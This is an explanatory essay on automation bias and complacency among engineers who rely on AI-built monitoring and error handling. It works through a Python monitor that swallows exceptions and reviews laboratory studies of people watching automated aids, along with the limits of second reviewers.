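# Automation bias in engineering teams: trusting AI-built monitoring and error handling that operators cannot inspect

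## What monitoring and error handling do, and why people stop checking them

Automation bias is relying on an automated system's output instead of finding and weighing the evidence oneself. In *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) trace the phrase to a study of pilots in a simulated flight, and they found the same tendency among clinicians who read breast X-rays with computer help. Engineering teams now face a version of this problem. A program that runs a shop or a bank contains a good deal of code that runs only when something breaks, and more code that watches for failures. AI systems increasingly write both. When such code fails, it often reports nothing, and the operator (anyone responsible for a running system, including an engineer on call) sees the same screen as when everything is working.

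### From a fault to a person who acts

Error handling is code that determines what a program does when an operation fails. Most problems first appear inside a program as exceptions, which *Errors and Exceptions*, part of the official Python tutorial, defines as errors that occur while a program is running, such as a division by zero or a missing file. A programmer can prepare for one by putting the risky operation in a `try` clause and the response in an `except` clause that names a type of error. If an error of that type occurs, the program skips the rest of the `try` clause, runs the `except` clause and continues. An error of another type passes to any enclosing `try` statement. If nothing there matches it, the program stops and prints an error message.

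When a request from one program to another fails, often no answer comes back. *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter*, an article from Amazon's cloud computing arm, AWS, describes the usual tools for dealing with this. A timeout is the longest that a program will wait for an answer. When it runs out, the program gets an error that it can handle. A retry sends the same request again, which often works because many faults are brief or affect only some requests. But retries can also overload a system. If five layers each try three times, a failing database at the bottom can receive 243 times its normal load, so Amazon's programs wait longer between successive tries (backoff) and limit their number. A fallback is a substitute result or mode for when the normal one fails, such as yesterday's price list when the price service is down.

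Retries and fallbacks keep a service running through small faults, but they also hide evidence of those faults. AWS acknowledges that retries can mask failures. If a service allows three tries, a request that always succeeds on the third looks healthy from outside, if a bit slow, until it needs a fourth and fails.

Heartbeats and health checks are designed to provide evidence of whether a system is working. A heartbeat is a signal that a component sends at regular intervals to show that it, or a connection, is working, so a missing signal indicates a problem. A health check is an automated test of whether a component is working. Open Liberty's *Health checks for microservices*, which documents an open-source Java server, describes a scheme in which a service reports UP if every configured check succeeds and DOWN if any fails. UP therefore means only that the checks someone thought to configure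 have passed. AWS's *Choosing the right health check with Elastic Load Balancing* distinguishes liveness, local and dependency checks, which roughly test whether the machine responds, whether its own software works, and whether it can reach the other systems it needs. Some checks test neither the machine's software nor its connections to other systems.

Monitoring ends in an alert, which Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter by the engineers who keep the company's services running, defines as a notification intended for a human. An urgent alert, called a page, interrupts someone at work or at home. Google's teams avoid requiring anyone to "stare at a screen to watch for problems". They also try to keep pages rare, because people who receive too many begin to skim or ignore them. Both policies are sensible, but together they mean that people on a well-run team normally receive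 no pages and don't look for problems until one arrives.

A fault reaches a person through an exception, a handler, a status or missed heartbeat, an alert rule and a pager, in that order. Google wants everyone on a team to be able to understand this path. If it breaks near the beginning, every later step keeps working but with false input.

### A monitor that always shows "connected"

The short Python program below watches the link between an online shop and its warehouse.

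```python
import time

def monitor(connection, dashboard):
    status = "connected"
    while True:
        try:
            connection.ping(timeout=2)  # error if no reply in 2 seconds
            status = "connected"
        except Exception:
            pass                        # do nothing and carry on
        dashboard.show(status)
        time.sleep(5)
```

While the link works, the program sends a small test message (a ping) about every five seconds, gets a reply almost at once, and puts "connected" on the dashboard. An alert rule pages the on-call engineer if the dashboard shows anything else.

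At 14:10 the link drops. The next ping waits two seconds and raises an exception. `except Exception` catches nearly every kind of error, and `pass` does nothing with it. The variable `status` still holds "connected" from the last success, so the program sends that to the dashboard. The cycle repeats five seconds later, so the program detects that the link is down about 500 times an hour and discards the information each time.

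| | 14:00, link working | 14:20, link down |
|---|---|---|
| Status on the dashboard | connected | connected |
| Time between updates | 5 seconds | 7 seconds |
| Pages to the engineer | none | none |
| Orders reaching the warehouse (not on the dashboard) | all | none |

The two extra seconds are the only trace on the screen, and no one would notice them. Programmers call this a swallowed exception, an error that code catches but neither reports nor passes on. It results in a silent failure, in which the system appears to work and no one gets a usable signal of the problem. Even the fresh updates are misleading, because they are only a heartbeat, a signal that the monitor itself is running.

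The program would be safer with no error handling. Without the `try` and `except` lines, the first failed ping would stop it with an error message, and the dashboard would stop updating. The handler also hides mistakes in the monitor's own code. If the author had misspelt `ping`, every attempt would raise an error, the handler would discard it, and the dashboard would show "connected" from the first day without having tested anything. Python's tutorial advises programmers to name the specific errors they expect and let the rest through, and it says a catch-all handler should usually record the error and then raise it again. This monitor does neither, though setting the status to "disconnected" in the `except` clause would fix the fault shown here.

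### Four ways to go wrong with it

Suppose the engineer placed a test order every morning in the first weeks and confirmed that it reached the warehouse. After three months of seeing "connected", she stopped. If the risk warranted the test, this is automation complacency, which means checking an automated system less often than one should, so that its failures go unnoticed. It can last for years without doing any harm.

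Automation bias concerns what an operator does with evidence. At 14:30 the warehouse manager phones her to report that no orders have come in for twenty minutes. She glances at the dashboard, reads "connected", and replies that it must be a slow afternoon. The manager's report was good evidence of a problem, but she relied on the dashboard status instead of weighing that evidence.

Such habits lead to omission and commission errors. In *Automation*, a report to NASA on laboratory studies of the subject, Skitka describes an omission error as failing to notice a problem because the automated aid did not detect it. The engineer's inaction between 14:10 and the phone call is an example. A commission error is following an automated instruction without verifying it, or despite contrary information. Suppose the team also has an automated assistant that infers from the status that the link is healthy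 and recommends restarting the order service. The engineer restarts it without opening the warehouse's own log, which shows no traffic since 14:10, and loses the orders waiting in the service's memory.

Alberdi and colleagues connect omission and commission errors to two terms from research on warnings, reliance and compliance. Reliance means taking no action because the system indicates that all is well, and compliance means acting because it gives a warning. Undue reliance leads to omission errors and undue compliance to commission errors. A swallowed exception gives no warning, so it leads directly to omission errors. It leads to a commission error only when something downstream gives advice based on the false "connected" status.

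The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* describes complacency and automation bias as overlapping phenomena in which attention plays the central part. In its account, complacency appears when other tasks compete for the operator's attention.

### When not checking is reasonable

Nobody can check everything, and relying on a good monitor is often right. A little arithmetic gives the word "warranted" some content. Let a check cost *c* hours of work, let silent failures begin at an average rate of λ per day, and let each undetected day cost *D* hours of cleaning up. If the engineer checks every *T* days, a failure lasts about *T*/2 days before she finds it, so the total cost per day is

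*c*/*T* + λ*DT*/2,

which is smallest when *T* = √(2*c*/λ*D*). Take a five-minute check, one silent failure in 200 days, and ten hours of cleaning up per undetected day. The best interval is then a little under two days. If the monitor is ten times as reliable, it is a little under six. Better automation justifies fewer checks, but a tenfold improvement only cuts them to about a third.

The difficult quantity is λ, which the engineer will probably estimate from her three months of seeing "connected". This monitor always shows "connected", whether the link is up or down, so by Bayes' rule the display should not change her estimate at all. A run of good readings is a reason to trust a monitor only if the readings would have been different when something was wrong. Her early test orders were real evidence, because a broken link would have made them fail. Reliance based on those tests is justified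 and reliance based on the display is complacent, but the two feel the same to the engineer.

Watching the dashboard more closely would not have helped either. More checking has to mean checking against something independent of the monitor.

Automation bias is different from ignorance. A new colleague who does not know that the monitor can be wrong or that the warehouse keeps a log may make the same mistakes without skipping any check they knew was necessary. Telling them would be a reasonable cure for ignorance, but it does not seem to cure automation bias. In one experiment, Skitka told students that their monitoring aid could miss events or give faulty information, and that their other instruments were always accurate, but the students still made both kinds of error.

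Some researchers dislike the word "complacency" because it blames the operator. Alberdi and colleagues cite Neville Moray's argument that the tool is often at fault, and a suggestion by Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon that operators know an aid is imperfect but depend on it anyway to save attention for other work. The connection monitor case partly supports these views. The engineer stopped placing test orders, but whoever designed the display had left her no other way to check the connection's actual state with her own tools.

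### Three meanings of "cannot inspect"

An operator who says she cannot inspect a monitor may only mean that nobody has time to read it. Anyone who reached the `except` clause above would probably spot the fault, but the same two lines are easy to miss in a pull request (a proposed code change that colleagues review before merging it) several thousand lines long. More time may not be enough. The software engineering professor Diomidis Spinellis (2026), in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, points out that programmers working by hand on unfamiliar code must understand it before they can change it successfully. A reviewer can approve an AI-written change that has already passed its automated tests without understanding it, while believing that they do. Spinellis counts a missing handler that the reviewer overlooks as an omission error. His argument rests on general psychology,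 including a study of how well students could explain sewing machines and can openers, so it gives a reason to expect poor reviews but does not establish how poor they are.

In other cases people have read the code and still do not know what it will do, because the behaviour appears only when something fails. For example, `connection.ping(timeout=2)` may take longer than two seconds, because AWS warns that some timeouts do not cover every step, such as looking up the other machine's address or setting up encryption. If the ping hangs at one of those steps, the loop never reaches its next line, and a dashboard that keeps its last reading shows "connected" indefinitely. The program gives no sign of this, and correcting the `except` clause would not fix it. An AWS article describes a milder case at Amazon, where a timeout of about 20 milliseconds caused trouble only just after new software went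 out, because the timer also covered setting up a new secure connection. Fallbacks are worse because they run so seldom. AWS's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems* warns that a bug in one can stay hidden for years, by which time the engineers who wrote it have probably forgotten how it worked. If an AI system wrote the fallback, perhaps nobody on the team ever knew how it worked.

The remaining possibility is that the monitor is itself a model. A team might feed its logs to a language model and have it judge whether anything is wrong. The surrounding code may be short and clear, but the judgement comes from billions of numerical parameters, and nobody can work out a rule by reading them. Engineers can cause a failure on purpose and see whether the model raises an alert, but this only shows how it responds to the failures they tried.

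The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an early form of this difficulty in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She argued that if a computer makes decisions faster than a person can, and from more information, the person cannot check in real time that it is following its rules. The person can only judge whether the results look acceptable, yet the plant may have installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough. The computers she described at least had rules that someone had specified. She concluded that if an operator must follow a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to make them by methods and at a speed the operator can follow, even if that is less efficient. Google's engineers similarly tend to avoid "magic" systems that try to learn alert thresholds or detect causes automatically.

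### The hardest task with the least practice

That difficulty is part of a larger argument. In *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) explain that an irony, in Bainbridge's sense, is a solution that worsens the problem it was meant to reduce. Bainbridge wrote mainly about process plants, where designers saw the operator as unreliable and automated as much as they could. They left the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate, which were mostly watching the automation and taking over when it failed.

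Operators need skill to take over from automation, and skill decays without use. So does knowledge of how a plant behaves, which people learn by acting on it and seeing the result rather than in a classroom. Operators also need a sense of what the process is doing at the moment. Manual operators would come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before a shift to get it, but someone who must step in quickly has only minimal information. The automation hands over control when something unusual is happening, so the operator needs more than average skill. An engineer paged at three in the morning to repair a link that has run without intervention for a year is in much the same position.

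Bainbridge cited research on vigilance which had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens, so the display needs an automatic alarm. The operator probably won't notice if that alarm stops working, because people do not monitor automation effectively once it has run acceptably for a long time. Making operators write down the readings does not solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it until the trend is beyond control, much as retries do in software. Bainbridge's rule for designers was that "automatic systems should fail obviously", which the connection monitor did not do.

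*Ironies of Automation* is a short argumentative paper that draws on other people's studies of plants and flight decks, and not all of it applies to software. Its passages on manual control have little counterpart in an on-call engineer's work, but the part about diagnosis does apply, possibly with more force. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of 1983 relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would lack those skills. A team that has had a coding agent (an AI system that plans, writes and changes code with little step-by-step direction) build its monitoring from the start may never have had anyone who did the work by hand. For rare events that someone must notice quickly, Bainbridge recommended artificial help, "if necessary even alarms on alarms", although nothing would then monitor the last alarm in the series. The paper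 also concludes that the automated systems that work best, and so hardly ever need a person, may be the ones whose operators need the most training.

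## Laboratory experiments on people who watch automated monitors

Bainbridge argued in 1983 that people stop watching automation effectively once it has run well for a while, but hardly anyone had tested the idea by then. Thackray and Touchstone (1989) tested it for the US Federal Aviation Administration in *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*. They expected to confirm the idea, but their results mostly did not support it.

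Forty students each watched a simulated radar screen for two hours. Sixteen aircraft moved along two flight paths, and the students had to spot any two on the same path at the same altitude. These pairs are hard to spot because finding one means comparing altitude readings over and over. Half the students had a computer aid that announced 22 of the 24 pairs. It missed one in the first half hour and one near the end.

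Each of the 20 aided students therefore had two chances to catch a failure of the aid, and they caught 35 of the 40. The 20 unaided students, who saw the same aircraft, caught 36. The aided students took twice as long to find the first unannounced pair (28 seconds on average against 14), but by the end the groups were about equally quick. The aid helped when it worked, since students found the pair in under seven seconds after an alert, while unaided students averaged about 20 seconds in the first hour and 30 in the second.

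Thackray and Touchstone thought motivation might explain the result. They had told the students who had the aid that backing it up was an important part of the job, and in their experience students took the simulation seriously. They also warned against generalising from two hours in a laboratory to systems that rarely fail.

### Three tasks at once

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, produced the effect by giving people more to do. According to Prinzel (2002), in *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction*, they reasoned that the radar session was fairly short and gave the students only one task, whereas complacency in pilots' incident reports tends to arise when pilots have many. The new experiment was a flight simulation with three simultaneous tasks. People steered to keep an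 aircraft on target, managed its fuel supply and watched the engine gauges. A program detected and dealt with most malfunctions, but people had to notice the ones it missed.

*Multi-Task Performance in Computer-Aided Systems* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2008) reports a main experiment with 24 people who were not pilots. Each did four half-hour sessions, divided into ten-minute blocks with 16 malfunctions each. For half of the participants, the program's reliability stayed constant, with 14 of the 16 malfunctions handled (87.5%) for some people and 9 of the 16 (56.25%) for others. For the other half, it switched between those two levels every ten minutes.

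People whose program had constant reliability caught 33% of the malfunctions it missed, compared with 82% for people whose program varied in reliability. The gap appeared after about 20 minutes. In a second experiment, 16 people watched the gauges with nothing else to do. They caught nearly all the malfunctions, whatever the program's reliability.

Surprisingly, the level of reliability seemed to matter little. By Prinzel's account, people did equally badly with a program that missed seven malfunctions in every ten minutes and one that missed two. Prinzel borrows an explanation from the psychologist Ellen Langer, who argued that people form an impression of a thing when they first encounter it and don't reconsider while it keeps appearing in the same form. A program whose reliability keeps changing gives them a reason to reconsider. This may be right, but the 24 people were split among four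 schedules, and about six per schedule is too few to show that two schedules are equivalent.

The extra tasks are a better explanation than session length for why the radar study found so little. Thackray and Touchstone's students worked for two hours without a break, as long as all four of the 1993 sessions together, and the 1993 effect needed only 20 minutes. The response deadline probably matters too. The radar students had 90 seconds to respond, so someone who took 28 seconds over an unannounced pair still counted as having caught it. In a later version of the flight simulation, people had ten seconds. A short deadline turns slow responses into misses, so the difference between the two experiments may be smaller than it looks from their percentages.

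### Rarer failures, trained people and more practice

Even the better program in 1993 failed about once every five minutes, which would be intolerable in a real cockpit. Molloy and Parasuraman cut this to one failure in a half-hour session in *Monitoring an automated system for a single failure* (1996). When people had other tasks to do, fewer caught the failure if it came in the last ten minutes than in the first ten.

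Professional experience offers little protection. Singh and colleagues describe a follow-up in which pilots on the flight simulation missed failures much as non-pilots had. Thackray and Touchstone had used students in place of air traffic controllers. Metzger and Parasuraman tested actual controllers for *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management* (2005) and found that they detected a conflict less often when an aid had failed to announce it than when they worked without an aid.

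Practice does not seem to help either. In one study that Singh and colleagues review, people practiced all three flight tasks by hand for 30 or 60 minutes before the program took over the gauges. The longer practice did not reduce complacency, and people still monitored worse when the program's reliability was constant than when it varied. In a later series, longer manual practice made the work feel less demanding but did not significantly improve detection. Neither extra practice with the automation running nor feedback on performance affected detection. Presumably these people already knew how to read a gauge and correct a fault, so another half hour of practice taught them nothing new. Training that deliberately exposes people to automation failures is a different remedy.

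Temporarily handing the task back to people did help. Mouloua, Parasuraman and Molloy had people use the 87.5% program for 40 minutes, then gave some of them a 30-second warning and had them watch the gauges unaided for ten minutes. When the program took over again, those people caught more of its failures than before. This fits Langer's idea, since a change like ten minutes without the program might prompt someone to think about it again.

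### Where the eyes go

The leading explanation for these results is attention allocation, or how people divide their looking and thinking among competing tasks. Steering and fuel need constant action, while automation handles the gauges most of the time, so people look at the gauges less, which an eye tracker can test.

Bagheri and Jamieson repeated the 1993 experiment in 2004 and analysed the recordings further in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*. They tested 24 people at the same reliability levels. A faulty gauge reset itself after ten seconds, and nobody told participants when they had missed one. People whose program stayed at 87.5% reliability caught the smallest share of its failures and looked at the gauges least. Those whose program stayed at 56.25% looked more often and caught a larger share, so, unlike in 1993, the level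 of reliability mattered.

If a fault shows for ten seconds and someone glances at the gauges every *T* seconds, where *T* is more than ten, the probability that a glance falls within the fault is 10/*T*. Someone who glances every 30 seconds catches a third of the faults, and someone who glances every 12 seconds catches 83%. These figures are close to the two detection rates from 1993. On this simple account, glancing every 30 seconds instead of every 12 would be enough to explain the lower detection rate among people whose automation had constant reliability.

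But this assumes that people notice a visible fault whenever they look at it. By the eighth of the twelve blocks, the people with the reliable program were dividing their attention about as well as the other groups, but they still caught fewer failures. Prinzel reports a related result. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman moved the gauges to the centre of the screen in 1997, and people with constant reliability still missed failures. People can look at a display without taking in what it shows, much as Bainbridge's operators could copy down readings without noticing them. A team that puts its dashboard on a large screen on the office wall may therefore gain less than it hopes.

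Bagheri and Jamieson suggest that people look less at reliable automation because looking is so rarely rewarded. They calculated that the best policy was to look at the gauges every 4.3 seconds, or about 140 times in ten minutes. That would find seven failures with the less reliable program, or one in every 20 looks, and two with the more reliable one, or one in every 70.

### What people say about trust

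Singh and colleagues describe a 20-item questionnaire built roughly to identify people whose trust in automation puts them at risk of monitoring it poorly. It asks about everyday automation such as cash machines and cruise control. Scores are stable when people retake it (a correlation of 0.87), but Prinzel describes their relationship with poor monitoring as modest. Singh and colleagues think a trusting attitude leads to poor monitoring only in combination with something else, such as unfamiliar equipment, a heavy workload or fatigue.

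Prinzel found that people who were confident in their own monitoring were less prone to complacency but more limited in how they used automation to manage their workload. A team would probably learn more by finding out when each engineer last tested a monitor than by asking whether they trust it.

### Is complacency a real thing?

Some researchers object to the concept of complacency itself. Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, use it as their main example of a folk model, an everyday notion presented as a scientific one. They object that such a model replaces one label with another without breaking it down into things that researchers can measure. They also say that no evidence can refute it, and that people apply it to situations it was never meant for. The explanation can become circular when someone says an operator missed a failure because she was complacent,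 then cites the missed failure as evidence of her complacency.

Prinzel's own report contains an example of the stretching. In 1987 an airliner crashed after take-off from Detroit, killing 154 people, because the crew had not extended the flaps and slats on its wings. Investigators blamed the crew's failure to use the taxi checklist and listed the take-off warning system's failure to sound as a contributing factor. Prinzel, following an earlier author, adds that the crew relied complacently on the automation. They may have, but Prinzel's account doesn't show how often they normally checked the flaps, or that they skipped the checklist because they trusted the warning system.

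Defenders of such concepts reply that many experiments support them, and that researchers can measure them through behaviour, bodily signs and questionnaires. In *Controversy in human factors constructs and the explosive use of the NASA-TLX* (2014), De Winter proposes a compromise on two similar terms, workload and situation awareness. On this view, the terms are closer to summaries of what a measuring procedure produces than to names for something that exists in the operator's head, and they are worth keeping if they are useful.

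The eye-tracking work partly answers the first two charges. It counted glances instead of inferring a state of mind, which fits Dekker and Hollnagel's recommendation that the field study how people perform. It also showed that the claim of complacency can be tested, because it produced evidence against it. Complacency should grow as people spend longer with a reliable machine, but Bagheri and Jamieson's participants monitored more efficiently as the session went on. The charge that the term is stretched too far still stands, particularly when someone applies it after an accident without any record of how often people had been checking.

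### When looking less is rational

Neville Moray objects that a missed failure does not show that someone looked too seldom, because attention is limited and even the best possible schedule of glances will miss some failures. To call a person complacent, researchers have to work out the best schedule and then show that the person looked less often than it requires.

This is why Bagheri and Jamieson built their model. Let *x*, *y* and *z* be the number of looks per second at the gauges, the steering display and the fuel display. They assumed that a person can manage one look per second at most, so *x* + *y* + *z* ≤ 1. Each task has a cost *C*, which runs from 1 if the person never looks at it down to 0 if they look at nothing else. The best schedule is the one that minimises

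*C*₁(*x*) + *C*₂(*y*) + *C*₃(*z*).

The experimenters found the shape of each cost curve by having people look at a single display in time with a metronome and recording how badly they did at different speeds. The result was *x* = 0.23, *y* = 0.65 and *z* = 0.12 for the reliable program, and almost identical for the unreliable one. By that standard, people with the constant 87.5% program did look at the gauges too little, at least early on.

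The standard is open to question, though, because it scored neglect of the gauges by the percentage of failures missed, so missing both of two failures counted as heavily as missing all seven of seven. That scoring largely guarantees that reliability makes no difference to the best schedule. If each missed failure instead carries a fixed penalty, people should check a program less often when it fails less often, which strengthens Moray's defence of the people who looked less.

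Whether someone checks too little depends on how much harm a missed failure does and who bears it. Suppose the engineer with the online shop is deciding whether to place a test order this morning. The figures here are invented. The test takes ten minutes, and there is a 1 in 500 chance that the link has failed silently since the last one. If it has and she skips the test, she will lose 20 hours to repairs and awkward meetings. The company will lose the equivalent of 400 hours, counting her time, other people's time, refunds and lost orders.

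| | Engineer | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the failure goes unnoticed | 20 hours | 400 hours |
| Expected loss from skipping the test (loss ÷ 500) | 2.4 minutes | 48 minutes |
| Cost of the test | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Is the test worth doing? | no | yes |

If *p* is the chance of a failure, *c* the time a check takes, and *L* the time someone loses to a failure, checking saves that person or company time on average when *pL* > *c*. For the engineer, that means a chance of failure above 1 in 120, and for the company, above 1 in 2,400. Between those figures, the engineer is better off skipping a test that the company would want her to run. The conclusion holds even if the test is imperfect, since one that caught only half of all failures would still save the company 24 minutes on average.

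Telling her to be more vigilant is unlikely to change much, because she has made no mistake and her attention has not lapsed. The test takes ten minutes of company time, but it feels like her own time because her manager counts finished features, not test orders. The company could start counting test orders, or it could shorten the test. If the test took two minutes, it would be worth her while without any change in incentives.

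The operator is complacent by the company's standard but not by her own. Under Moray's argument, then, an individual can be free of complacency while the organisation still has too little checking.

### From the flight simulator to the on-call engineer

The conditions that produced the effect are common in software teams. An on-call engineer usually has other work to do, and a connection monitor behaves the same way day after day. The experiments give good reason to expect that the engineer will look at the monitor less and notice less when they do look, and that experience and general practice won't prevent this.

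The detection rates from these experiments do not apply to engineers on call. The 33% rate comes from people who met a failure every few minutes in half-hour sessions, whereas an engineer may be on call for days at a time and go months between silent failures. The single-failure study suggests that detection gets worse with a longer wait, but nobody can extrapolate from a half-hour session to a wait of several months. Thackray and Touchstone thought a definite answer might need lengthy field studies, in which researchers introduce rare failures into realistic work.

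Participants in the laboratory had less time to catch a fault than engineers have with most software. A simulated gauge fault disappeared after ten seconds, but a broken warehouse link stays broken until someone repairs it, so one good check a day would find it within a day. But the laboratory faults were much easier to see. When the program failed to correct a malfunction, the gauge still showed it, whereas a swallowed exception leaves nothing on the display, so checking the display more often doesn't help.

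People in the simulator also could not change the display. Hollnagel and Dekker describe a study of anaesthetic teams who, before each operation, relabelled the channels of a new patient monitor and rearranged its screen to follow fast changes in blood pressure. They argue that systems mostly work because people make adjustments like these, and that designers are wrong to treat this variability as a defect. An engineer who distrusts a dashboard can likewise add a second check if she understands the system well enough to know where to put it.

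Besides the altitude pairs, the students in the radar study had to watch for three Xs replacing an aircraft's altitude, a sign that the reading had been lost. They missed none of these in two hours and got no slower at spotting them, although they reported growing tired and bored. Over the same period, unaided students began taking longer to find the altitude pairs. If a monitor replaces its reading with an obvious "no data" when a ping fails, a tired engineer gets the kind of signal that the students found easier to spot.

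## Wrong advice, missing advice and whether a second person helps

The automation in the 1993 flight simulation could fail only by missing a malfunction. A tool that recommends actions can also recommend the wrong one. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured how people respond to both kinds of failure, in an experiment that Skitka describes in her report to NASA.

Eighty students flew eight short simulated flights. They held a marker on a moving target with a joystick, watched some gauges, and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed certain points on a map. Half also had an aid that displayed a message when a gauge or map point needed a response, along with the action to take. Of the 100 such events, the aid handled 88 correctly, gave no message for six and gave a wrong instruction for six. The gauges and the map were always right, and the students knew it.

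Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, compared with 3% for students without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it 65% of the time, although the gauges or the map contradicted it. Nearly a quarter of the students with the aid followed all six wrong instructions, and only one followed none.

Even so, students with the aid did better overall. The table shows the average number of correct responses. Skitka doesn't report the 6.0 separately; it is the total minus the other figures.

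| Events | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that it failed to announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 with a wrong instruction | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

On these figures, each missing message cancelled the benefit of about three correct ones, and each wrong instruction cancelled the benefit of about five. If people had behaved the same way, the aid would have stopped being worthwhile once it failed on about one event in five. These ratios are rough because Skitka counted any response to an unannounced event, even a wrong one, as noticing it. They also treat every event as equally important, but in a running system one missed outage can do more harm than slightly better handling of a great many routine events does good.

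On average, the students underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced 81% of events when the true figure was 94%. Those who agreed that it let them off-load responsibility made more omission errors (correlation 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66). But they answered that question after the flights, so some may have been explaining their mistakes to themselves.

Professional pilots also followed false advice. Aviation Today (2000) describes simulated flights in which the cockpit display falsely reported an engine fire. Virtually all the pilots shut down an engine, although the experimenters had reminded them beforehand that there were five other indicators of a fire. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

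### When the aid is wrong and when it is gone

Skitka's figures suggest that wrong advice does more harm than missing advice, but her experiment was not designed to compare them. The students also met several failures, so they had some reason to expect more. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015) compared wrong and missing advice at the first failure, after the aid had worked every time. This is closer to the situation of a team whose monitor has never failed.

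In one experiment, participants diagnosed faults in a simulated process control system. The aid gave the right diagnosis for several trials, then without warning gave one group a wrong diagnosis and another group none at all. A control group never had the aid. While the aid was right, it made people faster and more accurate. People took longer and were somewhat less accurate when it gave no diagnosis, and their accuracy fell much further when it gave a wrong one.

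"Missing" meant something different in the two experiments. The participants in the 2015 study could see that they had no diagnosis. Skitka's students could not see that a message was missing, because the aid was also silent when nothing needed doing. That gives three situations for an engineer on call:

| During a fault | Nearest laboratory condition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No page arrives, and the engineer is busy with something else | Skitka's aid gives no message | 41% missed, against 3% without an aid |
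| The engineer is looking for a fault, and the monitor reads "healthy" | Wickens and colleagues' aid gives a wrong diagnosis | much less accurate |
| The engineer is looking for a fault, and the monitor has visibly stopped | Wickens and colleagues' aid gives no diagnosis | slower and somewhat less accurate |

The shop's "connected" status belongs in the first row until 14:30 and in the second row after the warehouse manager phones. From then on it works as wrong advice, although the resulting error is still one of omission. If the dashboard had been blank, she would have had to check the link some other way, perhaps in the warehouse's log, but she stopped looking because it showed "connected".

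The 2015 study is not an exact match, because its participants already knew they had a fault to diagnose. If nobody is looking at the monitor at 14:10, it helps little that the monitor has visibly stopped.

### What a second person ought to add

Engineering teams often deal with individual mistakes by adding a person, such as a reviewer for each pull request or a second engineer on call. If each person misses 40% of problems, independently of the others, two people would both miss 16% (0.4 × 0.4) and three would all miss 6.4%.

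This calculation assumes that the errors are independent, meaning that one person's miss says nothing about whether the other will miss the same problem. If each misses a share *p* of problems, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the share that both miss is

*p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*).

If *p* is 40%, that is 16% when ρ is 0, 28% when ρ is 0.5, and 40% when ρ is 1, in which case the second person adds nothing.

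The calculation also assumes that people try as hard together as they do alone. Suppose two reviewers each relax because the other is there, and their individual miss rates rise from 40% to 60%. Even if their errors are independent, they jointly miss 36%, so nearly all the benefit of adding a second reviewer is lost. At about 63% each, they would do no better than one reviewer working alone with a 40% miss rate.

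### What pairs did in the simulator

Skitka and colleagues (2000), in *Automation bias and errors*, tested this with 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. They used the same tasks as the earlier experiment, over four flights instead of eight, and the aid again missed six events and gave six wrong instructions. In each pair, the pilot steered and pressed the buttons. The co-pilot shared responsibility for watching the display and also had 75 multiplication problems to solve.

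Pairs were as likely as people working alone to miss unannounced events and to follow wrong instructions. Overall, participants missed 31% of the unannounced events and followed 54% of the wrong instructions.

The lack of a significant difference is good evidence that the two people's errors were not close to independent, because independent errors would have produced a large difference. If someone working alone missed 31% of the six events, or 1.85 of them, an independent pair should have missed about 0.6. Given how much scores varied, the uncertainty on that gap of roughly 1.3 events (its standard error) was only about 0.4. A small benefit from the second person could still have gone undetected.

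Skitka's report discusses social loafing, the tendency to put in less effort in a group. It cites an experiment by Harkins and Szymanski in which people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors at spotting brief flashes on a screen as people working alone. Skitka and her colleagues suggest that a computer can have the same effect as a human teammate. If so, someone working "alone" with an aid is already loafing. But the co-pilots in Skitka's experiment also had sums to do, and both members of a pair were looking at the same messages on the same display, so the experiment can't separate these explanations.

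It did test some remedies. One group of students were told they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and map, and a second group were told they had to. A third group also had to verify everything, and were taught about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. The first group followed 64% of the wrong instructions, the second 55% and the third 43%. Only the third group's improvement was statistically clear. Adding the word "Verify" to every message on the screen made no difference.

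None of these measures reduced omission errors. This may be because students who have learned to distrust the aid's instructions can apply that lesson whenever one appears, but nothing prompts them to check when the aid misses an event. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The crew experiment is consistent with that if "prevent" means "eliminate", but a drop from 64% to 43% would still be useful.

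Making people accountable has had mixed results. In a 1998 study of airline pilots in computerised cockpits, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that imposing accountability did not significantly change the pilots' performance. Pilots who felt accountable anyway were more likely to check the automation against other instruments, but the researchers noticed this only afterwards, so it may just mean that careful pilots both feel accountable and check more. In an experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reduced students' errors by making them answerable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Perhaps the pilots' profession already held them to account, so an experimenter could add little. If so, making someone responsible for a monitor that nobody owns should help more than putting extra pressure on an engineer who already feels responsible for one.

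### Why engineers miss the same things

People on an engineering team usually share their sources of information. If the dashboard shows "connected" while the link is down, everyone who opens it sees the same wrong status. Suppose relying on the dashboard hides 30% of problems from everybody, and each person independently misses one in seven of the rest. Each person then misses 40% overall, as before, but adding people helps much less.

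| People checking | All miss it, independent errors | All miss it, shared dashboard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 16% | 31% |
| 3 | 6% | 30% |
| 5 | 1% | 30% |

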